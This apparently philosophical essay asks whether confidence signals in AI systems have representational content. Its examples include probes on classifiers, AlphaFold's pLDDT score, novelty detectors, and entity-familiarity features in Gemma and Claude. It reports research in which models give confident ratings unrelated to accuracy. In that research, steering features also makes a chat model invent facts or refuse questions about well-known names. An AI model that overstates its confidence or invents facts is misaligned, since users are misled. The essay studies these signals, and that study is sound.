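Learning doesn't always give a new state a specific function. An infant's ability to recognise a particular face has one, because the learning mechanism evolved to track individuals by their faces. But classical conditioning links all sorts of things that occur together, and Shea thinks that until a new link affects behaviour, its only function is the unspecific one of tracking something useful. The unread probe doesn't affect behaviour either, but the engineers specified exactly what it should track, so it has the reasonably definite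 function of outputting a number that matches correctness. Even if gradient descent didn't give it that function, the engineers' design would.

But the probe's output needs more than a function to have content. On Millikan's theory, it also needs a consumer. On Shea's, a component has content when the information it carries helps explain how a system brings about some outcome. Here the output is itself the outcome, so saying that it matches correctness because it represents correctness would add nothing to the explanation.

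Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, reaches a similar conclusion using a stricter criterion. Wu distinguishes states that merely encode statistical regularities from states whose later use depends on what they are about. States of the second kind can be wrong by the standards of the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgment. When nothing reads the probe, its output has no later use, and the engineers can show that it was wrong only by checking it against their answer key.

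### Copied weights, lucky weights and Swampman

If functions come from history, two probes with identical weights can have different functions. Suppose a company copies the trained probe into 1,000 cameras because the original made good predictions. The copies were never trained, but on Millikan's theory they have a function because they are copies of something that worked. Shea's theory also covers them, since his evolutionary condition includes cultural transmission and the company deploys the copies by design.

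Suppose someone fills a probe with random numbers, for no particular purpose, and they happen to match the trained weights. This probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for the same photographs as the trained probe does. On both theories it has no function, because no training, copying or design explains its outputs.

Donald Davidson gave the best-known version of this problem in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. Swampman walks and talks like the man, but on theories that rely on history, his internal states represent nothing when he first appears. Millikan accepts this, as she accepts that his heart would have no function. According to Shea, she adds that our knowledge of human beings is knowledge of a historical kind, a species, so it could hold for Swampman only by accident. Shea finds this incomplete because Swampman would still fall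 if he stepped off a cliff, so Millikan has to explain why content, unlike falling, depends on history.

Shea's own explanation uses two swamp systems. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little to the side, so that they glance off its hand. If reliable results were enough for success, Misser would succeed every time an object bounced away. And if damage turned Catcher into Misser, the system would have a new goal and would not be malfunctioning. A history of feedback gives us a reason to call the misses failures. Shea therefore accepts that a swamp system has no content at first, but argues that it would soon acquire some by interacting with the world and learning. He limits this to fairly simple systems, and allows that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content from the start.

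Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think this can cover AI systems, since learning and design can take the place of evolution. That works for the trained probe but less well for the lucky one, whose weights are frozen. Unlike Swampman, the lucky probe doesn't learn from what happens to it, so it could run for years without acquiring a function. It would acquire one if somebody kept it because it worked, even though its weights wouldn't change.

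David Papineau defends historical theories by arguing that our ordinary notion of content doesn't have to fit swamp creatures, because they don't exist. This defence is weaker for probes, because an engineer can generate a million random ones and keep the one that does best on 1,000 photographs. This procedure is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, since the engineer tests each variant before choosing. With so many candidates, though, much of the winner's score may be due to chance. Landau and Keren describe a related problem in comparisons between networks. Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that chance correlations multiply as networks grow, and much of the apparent similarity between large models disappeared when they corrected for this.

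The two theories could differ on a probe that scored best on the test photographs by coincidence and fails on the next 1,000. On Millikan's theory, the engineer's purpose still gives the probe the function of predicting correctness, just as a can opener that opens nothing still has the function of opening cans. On Shea's, a lucky run does nothing to create a stabilised function, and a probe that works only on the test photographs doesn't produce its outcome robustly.

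### What the Qwen2.5 probes could read

A probe that succeeds on new cases may still reveal little about the network it reads. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on five Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems, with 500 questions per model and set. For each question, they sampled ten answers and measured how much these differed in meaning. They labelled a question "inconsistent" if the difference was above the median for that model and set, and trained probes to predict the label. A question therefore counted as consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer ten times.

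The probes read the model's activations at 21 depths in the network, at the end of the question and before the model generated any of its answer. Ghosh and colleagues defined the onset as the first depth at which a probe's AUROC was at least 0.65 and remained so at the next depth. On average, the onset came 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% of the way through for mathematics. An earlier test with five depths had supported this difference weakly, and they designed the 21-depth test after seeing those results.

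Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the early onset means that a network quickly detects if it can recall a fact. They trained another classifier on only the words of the question, giving more weight to rare words. At the onset layer, the probe did no better than this classifier in 9 of the 11 factual combinations that passed their checks. The AUROCs for the largest instruction-tuned model show this pattern.

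| Questions | Word counts | Probe at onset | Probe at its best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about well-known subjects | 0.838 | 0.796 | 0.879 |
| Facts about obscure subjects | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.863 |
| Hard short-answer facts | 0.802 | 0.729 | 0.853 |
| School arithmetic | 0.627 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| Easier competition mathematics | 0.716 | 0.672 | 0.767 |
| Harder competition mathematics | 0.738 | 0.740 | 0.804 |

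A probe on an early layer may only recognise topics on which the model tends to give varying answers, which anyone could do without looking inside the network. Deeper layers seem to offer more. At its best layer, the probe beat the word counts in all 11 factual combinations, by between 0.04 and 0.13, although choosing the best of 21 depths inflates these margins. A probe that relies on the topic is still predicting disagreement, but this reliance weakens the claim that the network has assessed its own ability to answer.

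The probes were trained to predict disagreement, but they were also useful for predicting correctness. Ghosh and colleagues rescaled three signals and used each to predict correctness on the 842 questions for which all three were available. The average squared error was 0.152 for the probes, 0.171 for the models' stated confidence and 0.147 for agreement among sampled answers. An engineer could reasonably use one of these probes to control a gate that releases correct answers. On both theories, the probe's signal would then represent correctness for the gate, despite its original training target.

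### Errors that probes detect and stated confidence misses

Detecting an error is also different from predicting a wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 900 corrupted versions by replacing the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Some wrong values were off by one, some were ten times too large or in the wrong unit, and the rest came from using the wrong operation or percentage. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish clean from corrupted problems in four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning.

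The probes' AUROC was above 0.98 for every model and stayed above 0.91 for kinds of error absent from training. But without extended reasoning, none of the four models hedged in any of the 258 answers checked for each. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence rating, the models almost always gave extreme values, and answers with the highest ratings were wrong about as often as those with the lowest.

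Yet the same probes couldn't predict which problems a model would solve in the clean version but fail in the corrupted one. Goel and colleagues found an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. This estimate is rough because, without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so fewer than a third of the cases could count as such failures. Goel and colleagues had also trained the probes to detect corruption rather than failure. The result shows that a corruption signal predicts failure poorly, but a probe trained on failure might still find something useful in the same activations.

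The title suggests that the models know about the errors and don't say so. In the paper itself, Goel and colleagues conclude only that a probe can decode the corruption, not that the model uses this information. One of their experiments supports this caution. When they had the models redo the corrupted step, the probes flagged 32% to 39% of problems instead of 96% to 100%, but accuracy hardly improved.

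In another experiment, they gave the probe a consumer. Whenever the probe raised the alarm, a program sampled four new versions of the current step and kept the one with the lowest probe score. With Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. The program succeeds when a step with a low score leads to the right answer, so on both theories a low score would come to mean to the program that the step leads to the right answer, although the probe was trained to detect errors in earlier steps. But four corrections are a very short history, and resampling alone could have produced some of them.

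### Whose representation is it?

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which scientists and philosophers talk about representation. At the first, a state represents anything it carries information about. At the second, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a form that something could easily use. At the third, the system must actually use it. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits different research, but they note that the first provides no account of misrepresentation. People wearing glasses that flip the image, for example, reach the wrong way for things, although their visual systems carry as much information as before.

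A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information, and a simple one also shows that the information is easy to extract, but probing alone can't show that the network uses it. Chalmers considers this a general weakness of probing, which researchers can partly fix by changing the activations and observing the effect on the network's output. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an example involving a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations to indicate a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit it. This suggests that the network was using information about the board, and that the probes had not simply learned the rules and computed the board from a record of the moves.

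A comparable experiment on the bird classifier would alter the activations until the probe's output fell from 0.9 to 0.2, then check whether the network named the bird differently. If it did, the network would be using those activations to name birds. Their content would depend on that use, and they might represent the shape of a beak rather than the correctness of a name.

Until someone connects the probe to a gate, then, its output isn't the network's representation on either theory, but it can still be the engineer's. If she built the probe to find misnamed birds and checks its output on a screen, she is using it as a driver uses a fuel gauge. On Shea's theory, the number can get its content from what she intends it to mean. On Millikan's, her purpose gives the probe a function and she is the consumer. If the screen shows 0.9 for photographs like the heron's, and only 30% of their names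 are correct, she is misinformed, but the network hasn't misrepresented its own reliability.

Suppose she now connects the probe to a gate that releases a name when the number is above 2/3. The number then has a consumer inside a larger system of network, probe and gate, and it represents something for that system. But the gate responds only to whether the number is above 2/3, so it would work equally well with 0.7 as with 0.9, even though training made 0.9 the best output by squared error. Any number above the threshold therefore has the same content as the original "high", which is "correct" on Millikan's theory and either "correct" or "probably correct" on Shea's. Wu might not accept even this as content of the demanding kind, because only the engineer's score, and nothing in the system itself, registers that a released name was wrong.

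The probe does not change the part of the system that names the birds, and the number is not that part's representation, just as a smoke alarm's signal is not the oven's. If the engineer fed the number back into the network and trained it to process a photograph again when the number was low, the network would become a consumer of the signal, and deleting the probe would change its answers.

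## AlphaFold's confidence score and its later uses

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. For each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, it also outputs a confidence signal, pLDDT, from 0 to 100. Like the bird classifier's probe, this signal comes from a small network that takes the activations of a larger one as input, but unlike the probe, it has had users since its release. Google DeepMind (2021) introduced it as a way to find the parts of a prediction that are likely to be reliable. Biologists soon took low scores as a sign that part of a protein has no fixed shape, and protein designers began searching for sequences with high scores.

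### The training target

pLDDT is short for "predicted local distance difference test". The test, lDDT, measures how well a predicted structure agrees with an experimental one. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, it starts with all pairs of atoms within a certain radius of each other in the experimental structure, usually 15 ångströms (1 ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). It then calculates the share of these distances that the prediction preserves to within 0.5 Å, 1 Å, 2 Å and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version, uses one carbon atom per residue.

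Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours within the radius. The prediction gets 8 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the residue's lDDT, their average, is 0.75, or 75 on AlphaFold's scale. Only nearby atoms count, so a protein with two accurate halves can score well even if the halves are wrongly positioned relative to each other.

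Training pushes pLDDT toward this value. DeepFold, a re-implementation of AlphaFold, divides the scale into 50 bins and trains the small network to assign each bin a probability. The score is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities, so a residue given equal chances of an lDDT of 90 or 40 gets a pLDDT of 65.

Experiments often can't locate the flexible parts of a protein. A residue without a measured position has no distances to compare and therefore no training target, so this part of the training doesn't directly lower its score.

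Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, tested the score on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. The best straight-line fit was lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so a predicted score (pLDDT) of 80 corresponds to a true score (lDDT) of about 78.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so individual predictions can still be far off.

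### Reading a predicted structure

*pLDDT*, a guide from EMBL-EBI, which hosts AlphaFold's database, explains how to use the score. Above 90, both the protein's backbone and the side chains attached to it are usually accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side chains are misplaced. Scores between 50 and 70 are low, and those below 50 are very low. The score's consumers also include two major software packages for X-ray crystallography, which convert pLDDT into an estimate of how spread out each atom's position is and remove low-scoring regions before fitting a prediction to experimental data.

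AlphaFold's own pipeline also contains a consumer of the confidence score. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) predicted structures for 98.5% of human proteins. Their system ran five models on each protein and ranked the results by average pLDDT. Removing the score would therefore have changed which structure ranked first.

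On Millikan's theory, the score's content in these uses is the degree of local agreement with an experimental structure, because that is what its consumers need. A chemist looking for a place where a drug could bind needs accurate side chains and may require a score of 90, while a biologist comparing overall shapes can accept 70. As with the gate whose penalty varies, these choices work only if different scores correspond to different conditions. Here, though, the condition itself comes in degrees, so a score of 80 can be wrong about a single residue whose true value is 50, and we don't have to decide which group of similar residues to count.

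Shea's theory gives the same result. High scores also correlate with having a fixed shape, but that correlation helps the chemist only because AlphaFold tends to predict fixed shapes accurately. Accuracy explains the chemist's success more directly.

### Low scores as a sign of disorder

Many proteins contain regions that keep changing shape, which biologists call intrinsically disordered. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cited an estimate that 37% to 50% of the residues in human proteins are disordered. They noticed that residues missing from experimental structures had much lower pLDDT scores, so they tested 1 − 0.01 × pLDDT as a measure of disorder. Its AUROC on a standard benchmark was 0.897, which was competitive with the best specialised program. They concluded that long regions with scores below 50 should be treated as "a prediction of disorder" and not as structures.

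AlphaFold 2 also has an output trained to predict whether an experiment would resolve a residue's position. That output did better on the same benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.921, as one would expect if pLDDT detects disorder only as a by-product of estimating accuracy.

A low score can have other causes. EMBL-EBI notes that a region may have a definite shape that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues also found that accuracy was much lower for chains with many contacts to other kinds of chain. The shape of such a chain may depend on partners that AlphaFold 2 did not receive as input.

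*Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3* (Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues, 2025) compared disorder predictors on newly annotated proteins. On a set of 319 proteins, pLDDT from AlphaFold 2 ranked 11th and pLDDT from AlphaFold 3 ranked 13th. Another measure used AlphaFold 2's structures to calculate how much of each residue's neighbourhood would be exposed to water. It ranked third with an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.955 for the best program, PUNCH2. This comparison counted a residue as ordered only if an experiment had resolved its position, and left out 38% of residues as uncertain. On a second set, which treated nearly all residues without a disorder annotation as ordered, no AlphaFold-based measure reached the top ten.

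A program that labels low-scoring regions as disordered is right when those regions lack a fixed shape. On Millikan's theory, a low score therefore means "disordered" for that program once people keep using it because its labels have been right. On Shea's theory, the score has this content as soon as the program works robustly, since its makers designed it for the task. Explaining the program's correct labels in terms of accuracy would require the further fact that AlphaFold's predictions match experiments poorly where there is no fixed shape.

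The two uses can require incompatible things of one signal, as the gate and the router do at the nature reserve. This can happen with proteins that fold only under certain conditions.

### Proteins that fold only with a partner

Some disordered regions take on a stable shape when they bind to another molecule or when a cell chemically modifies them. Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues call this conditional folding. In *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* (2023), they measured how often AlphaFold 2 gives disordered residues a score of 70 or more.

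| Residues | Share scoring 70 or more |
|---|---|
| All residues in human proteins | 62.6% |
| Human residues that a program predicts to be disordered | 14.3% |
| Human residues in regions that experiments found to be disordered | nearly 30% |
| Residues in known conditional folders, from various species | 58.9% |

The 14.3% amounts to about 500,000 residues. If a score of 70 or more means "ordered", and the program identified disorder correctly, the score is false of most of these residues when the protein is alone.

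To find out what the high scores correspond to, Alderson and colleagues compared predictions with data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which can measure proteins in solution. They examined three proteins in detail. None had a stable structure when unbound and unmodified, but AlphaFold had confidently predicted structures that resembled their folded states. For α-synuclein, it predicted a long helix like the one the protein forms on lipid vesicles. For p27, the prediction differed from the experimental structure of the bound form by only about 0.5 Å.

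If a high score means that AlphaFold has predicted the local structure accurately, the score for p27 is correct for the bound form. But accuracy depends on which experimental structure the prediction is compared with. AlphaFold 2 was trained to match the structures recorded in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results, where a conditional folder typically appears in its folded state. Its prediction can therefore help a biologist study how p27 binds its partner, but it is misleading about how p27 behaves alone.

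The protein 4E-BP2 is harder to classify. Part of its predicted structure matches, to within about 0.35 Å, the four strands that the protein forms after a cell attaches phosphate groups to it. Another part contains helices like those it forms when bound to a partner called eIF4E. According to Alderson and colleagues, these two forms don't coexist. A high score can be correct about the first form for a residue deep among the strands, and about the second for a residue in a helix. But lDDT includes distances to neighbours up to 15 Å away, so for a residue near where the two parts meet, it includes distances between strands and helices that neither form would have. A high score there could be wrong even if matching any real form of the protein is enough to make a score correct.

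Alderson and colleagues also proposed using a high pLDDT to identify which regions already known to be disordered fold conditionally. The AUROC was 0.76 for about 1,400 conditional folders and 500 regions not known to fold, and it ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 when they took the conditional folders from one database at a time. The result is uncertain because some of the 500 may fold with partners that nobody has tested.

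On Shea's theory, "folds conditionally" is probably the content of the method's two signals combined, not of a high pLDDT score by itself. One signal indicates that the region is disordered when alone, and a high pLDDT score indicates that AlphaFold has found a shape the region can adopt. The content belongs to the combination because we need both facts to explain why the method works. Millikan's theory again leaves it unclear how to divide the content between the two signals.

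Low scores don't rule out conditional folding either. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* finds that conditional folders make up an important part of the regions scoring between 50 and 70, a range that Alderson and colleagues left out of their sequence comparison.

### What changed in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 handles proteins together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. It also produces structures differently, starting from randomly placed atoms and removing the randomness in many small steps. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that this method created one problem for the confidence score and another for disordered regions.

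Training runs only one step at a time, so it produces no finished structure that could be compared with the experimental one to train the score. Abramson and colleagues therefore had the system generate a complete structure during training, using fewer and larger steps. They compared this structure with the experimental one and trained the small network to predict the result. AlphaFold 3 scores each atom instead of each residue, and measures distances from that atom to certain atoms in nearby protein, DNA or RNA chains. The target is a modified lDDT, so it still measures local accuracy.

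AlphaFold 3 tended to produce plausible but spurious compact structures for disordered regions. AlphaFold 2 had usually shown these regions as long, loose ribbons, which readers had learned to recognise. Abramson and colleagues trained AlphaFold 3 partly on structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, so that AlphaFold 3 would produce ribbons too. When choosing among several predictions, they also favoured those with more surface exposed to water.

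These changes are meant to help readers recognise disorder, but they act on the structure and on the choice between structures. They would change the score's target only if the small network were also trained on the borrowed ribbons. A ribbon that closely matched AlphaFold-Multimer's would then count as accurate, and training would raise its score, the opposite of what someone looking for disorder wants. Abramson and colleagues report that the invented structures usually receive very low confidence, so readers can usually still recognise a misleading drawing by its score.

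AlphaFold 3 also reports disorder separately, in an output value that EMBL-EBI lists as "fraction_disordered". On Shea's theory, this separate signal makes it easier to explain the system's success by taking pLDDT to represent only accuracy. Both theories therefore give pLDDT the same content for readers of AlphaFold 3's structures as for readers of AlphaFold 2's.

### Designing proteins for a high score

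Protein designers work in reverse, starting with a shape they want and looking for a sequence that will fold into it. One method is to generate many sequences, have AlphaFold predict their structures, and keep the sequences whose predicted structures have the right shape and a high confidence score. Another is to change a sequence repeatedly, keeping changes that raise the score.

Both methods can weaken the link between score and accuracy. Suppose AlphaFold gives a score above 90 to 80% of sequences that fold as predicted and to 0.1% of those that don't. Among 1,000 natural proteins, of which 900 fold as predicted, about 720 would get a high score, and almost all of those would fold as predicted. But suppose a designer generates a million sequences, of which only 100 fold as predicted. About 80 of these would get a high score, and so would about 1,000 of the others, so only 7% of the high-scoring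 sequences would fold as predicted. The score distinguishes the two kinds of sequence as well as before, but far more of the sequences being scored don't fold as predicted.

Optimising a sequence is riskier still, because a change can raise the score by making the protein more stable or merely by exploiting an error in the small network. Some designs optimised with AlphaFold failed in the laboratory, and designers got them to work by using a separate network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for the same shapes. A search for high scores could also lead to a sequence like that of ataxin-8, a natural protein consisting of one methionine followed by 79 copies of the amino acid glutamine. AlphaFold 2 predicts that it forms a single long helix, with a score above 90 for every residue, but a program for detecting disorder classifies the whole protein as disordered. Alderson and colleagues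 think some such helices may be real, so this isn't a proven error, but the search could favour such a sequence whether or not the helix exists.

Choosing by confidence can improve accuracy. Abramson and colleagues used AlphaFold 3 to predict how antibodies bind to their targets, and selected the prediction with the highest score on a related measure of confidence in the contact between two chains. Selecting from 1,000 runs gave more accurate results than selecting from five. In that test, only the predicted structures varied, not the sequences. A designer who varies the sequence can also reach kinds of protein on which no one has checked the score.

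On Millikan's theory, a high score means to the designer that the sequence will fold as predicted, because only sequences that do so give her what she wants. If 93% of the high-scoring designs fail to fold as predicted, then 93% of the high scores are false, but they keep this content, just as a beaver's tail slap would still mean danger if most slaps were false alarms.

Shea's theory requires that the whole procedure succeed robustly. A designer who makes only the top-scoring sequence would usually fail, and if she had no better results with other shapes, the procedure would have no task function to give the score content. But if she tests 100 high-scoring sequences in the laboratory, she can expect about seven successes, compared with 0.01 from 100 sequences chosen at random. The procedure then succeeds reliably, and the score has content because it helps explain that success. If she always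 takes the 100 highest-scoring sequences, though, only the order of the scores matters. A score of 92 then has no more specific content for her than "more likely to fold than a sequence with 85", though it still represents a degree of accuracy for someone reading a natural protein's structure.

### When does a new use give a signal new content?

An old signal might gain new content if a new use lasts because it works, or if the new use leads engineers to change how they produce the signal. In the first case, neither theory sets a minimum number of years that the use must last.

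On Millikan's theory, past successes must help explain why the consumer still exists. One correct guess that a low-scoring region is disordered does not yet create such a history. The disorder programs are better candidates. In *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB*, Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto (2022) found that measures computed from AlphaFold's database were highly competitive at predicting disorder. After AlphaFold 3 appeared, Mehdiabadi and colleagues built a version of the same software for it, and they cite the success of the AlphaFold 2 version as their reason. The later program therefore exists partly because the earlier one worked. By then, at the latest, the software meets Millikan's conditions for a consumer. Shea's theory gives an earlier date, as it did for the router.

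The producer, however, did not change to suit its new users. As with the router, nobody shaped the signal for them, and the disorder programs were adapted to a score that had already finished training. If Millikan's theory requires both the producer and the consumer to change, the programs merely exploit a useful correlation. A weaker requirement, that people tested the score and the program together and kept the pair, would be enough to give the score new content. This weaker requirement seems better, because if a company builds a new machine around an old sensor and keeps the combination because it works, the sensor can misinform the company even if nobody alters it.

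Whether the new use affects how the score is produced matters more for whether the new content replaces the old. If engineers retrained pLDDT to be low for every region that is disordered when alone, it would detect disorder better, but it would also be low for p27's bound structure, which AlphaFold predicted to within 0.5 Å. Crystallographers would then discard accurate parts of predictions. If the engineers accepted this loss because the disorder programs had improved, disorder would explain why the score takes the values it does, and the crystallographers would be the ones relying on a by-product.

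Nothing like this has happened to pLDDT so far. To make disorder recognisable, Abramson and colleagues changed the predicted structures and kept local accuracy as the score's target. Mehdiabadi and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 often gives higher scores to regions where AlphaFold 2 was less confident, and suggest that this is why AlphaFold 3's pLDDT indicates disorder less reliably than AlphaFold 2's.

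## Signals that track whether an input is familiar

Biologists found a second use for AlphaFold's score in detecting disorder, and engineers often use an image classifier's confidence both to find wrong answers (error detection) and to find inputs unlike the training data (novelty detection). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, defined these as separate problems but proposed one signal for both, the highest probability the classifier gives to any label. Researchers have since built many signals specifically for novelty detection, and these are often worse at finding errors.

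### Training a detector for novelty or for errors

Suppose the designers of the bird classifier train a new detector. The training target is whether the name is correct for an error detector, and whether the photograph is unlike the original collection for a novelty detector. An error detector should flag the heron that the classifier called a crane, but a novelty detector should not. The earlier figures imply that the classifier misnamed between 60 and 100 familiar birds and correctly named between 20 and 60 novel ones, so the two targets differ on 80 to 160 of the 1,000 photographs.

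It is hard to train a network to detect novelty because novel inputs have so little in common. Li and colleagues, who criticised the use of a cat-and-dog classifier as a novelty detector, also tested some of the usual remedies. They trained one network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else, trained on examples of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it had learned to recognise.

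Another remedy trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all labels whenever it receives an outside image. This improved the detection of new classes in most tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the classifier should still be able to name.

Engineers can detect unfamiliar images without using examples from outside the training set by measuring how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this method could detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's training had never required the features that separate cats from dogs.

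A model of how common each kind of input is in the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which the training data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and the outside data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, −2 and 2 are equally rare, but 2 is about 7 times as common in the outside data as in the training data (*e*²), while −2 is about 400 times less common (*e*⁻⁶). "Rare in training" and "probably from somewhere else" are therefore different contents, since the first can be true of an input when the second is false.

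### How the detectors compare

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared signals from both lines of research on the same tasks in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They used each signal to control a gate and measured the error rate among the answers the gate released, averaged over all settings of the gate. The table shows some of these error rates for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The rates are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

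| Test images | Highest label probability | Distance from training images |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten classes | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Corrupted photographs of the ten classes | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| Photographs mixed with objects from other classes | 208 | 185 |

The distance signal did better only when the test included new kinds of object. Across the whole study, no newer method beat signals based on label probability over a realistic range of failures. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that researchers working on novelty detection usually say they aim to detect a classifier's failures, but then test whether a signal separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A signal can pass that test while missing every familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

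More recent work finds the same conflict. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained one network normally and another with CutMix, a method that pastes part of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate (77.8% against 77.3%) and better at flagging handwritten digits as unlike the photographs it was trained on, but its confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised to detect novel inputs did relatively poorly at detecting errors.

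Li, Sha and colleagues propose a gate with two signals, one for novelty and one for errors, which releases an answer only if both are high enough. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of released answers that are correct with the share of familiar images for which the gate releases a correct answer. When the foreign images were very unlike the training data, label probability alone scored 57.0, a novelty signal called Gram alone scored 46.1, and the two together scored 59.2. When the foreign images were closer to the training data, adding Gram to label probability left the score unchanged at 67.4.

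These comparisons are biased towards the double gate because they use the best thresholds for each test, and one of its two thresholds can always be set to have no effect. The double gate still had a small advantage in a fairer test, which used another novelty signal and thresholds fixed beforehand on different images. It scored 26.0, against 24.4 and 24.9 for the single gates.

This is a working version of the two-signal gate imagined for the bird classifier, so on Shea's theory its first signal represents familiarity. If Gram were the only signal feeding a gate scored on correct labels, it would be a poor signal of correctness.

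### Features for known and unknown names

A similar problem arises when someone asks a language model about a person absent from its training data. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals of whether a name is familiar in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some features in the middle layers were active for known names and others for unknown ones.

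As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often than usual and the known-name features less often. A few of the titles may have appeared in the training data, since different songs can share a title.

They also changed the features directly. Strengthening an unknown-name feature made the chat model refuse questions about well-known names, and strengthening a known-name feature made it invent facts about names when it would otherwise have refused to answer. They had found these features in the version of the model from before chat training, so chat training seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal. The features already had a use before then, because they affected the parts of the network that carry facts about a name to the point where the model produces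 its answer.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. Its "can't answer" features are active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Michael Batkin plays chess.

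Follow-up work shows that a model can have the signal but make little use of it. According to *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), activations in the Polish Bielik models separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly at every model size, yet the models said "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that refusals generally became rarer as names became better known, but one group of models never refused and always wrote a confident biography. Such models have no refusal mechanism for the signal to guide, so the signal can't get its content from one.

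*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the activations can suppress refusals as easily as it can produce them. It also warns that a gate based on familiarity will withhold more answers about obscure subjects, including some that would have been right.

### A known name and an unknown fact

The Anthropic researchers also asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. The researchers suggest that the model recognised his name, and that this suppressed the default refusal even though the model couldn't supply a paper. If the signal means "this name is familiar", it was accurate, but the refusal mechanism used it for something it didn't represent. The signal was false if it means "I can answer this".

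Suppose chat training used 1,000 questions about people, and the signal was active for the 700 with familiar names. The model could answer 630 of these correctly, but only 15 of the 300 about unfamiliar names. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, answering everything would score 645 − 2 × 355 = −65. Answering only when the signal is active would score 630 − 2 × 70 = 490, so training would strengthen the connection between the signal and the refusal mechanism.

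On Millikan's theory, the active signal means "I can answer this", because suppressing a refusal earned a point only when the model could answer the question. Similarly, "high" means "correct" for the bird classifier's gate. The active signal therefore misrepresented in the Karpathy case, as it did on 70 of the training questions.

Shea's theory gives the same result if this signal is the only link between the question and the refusal. The signal already matches familiarity perfectly, which gives a score of 490. If it instead perfectly matched what the model can answer, the score would be 645. But the findings of Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the signal also helps the model retrieve facts. Explaining that requires the signal's correlation with familiar names, because those are the names the model has facts about. The signal then represents familiarity, and a later signal, closer to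 the refusal, represents that the model can answer. In the Karpathy case, the earlier signal correctly represented the name as familiar, but the later one falsely represented that the model could answer.

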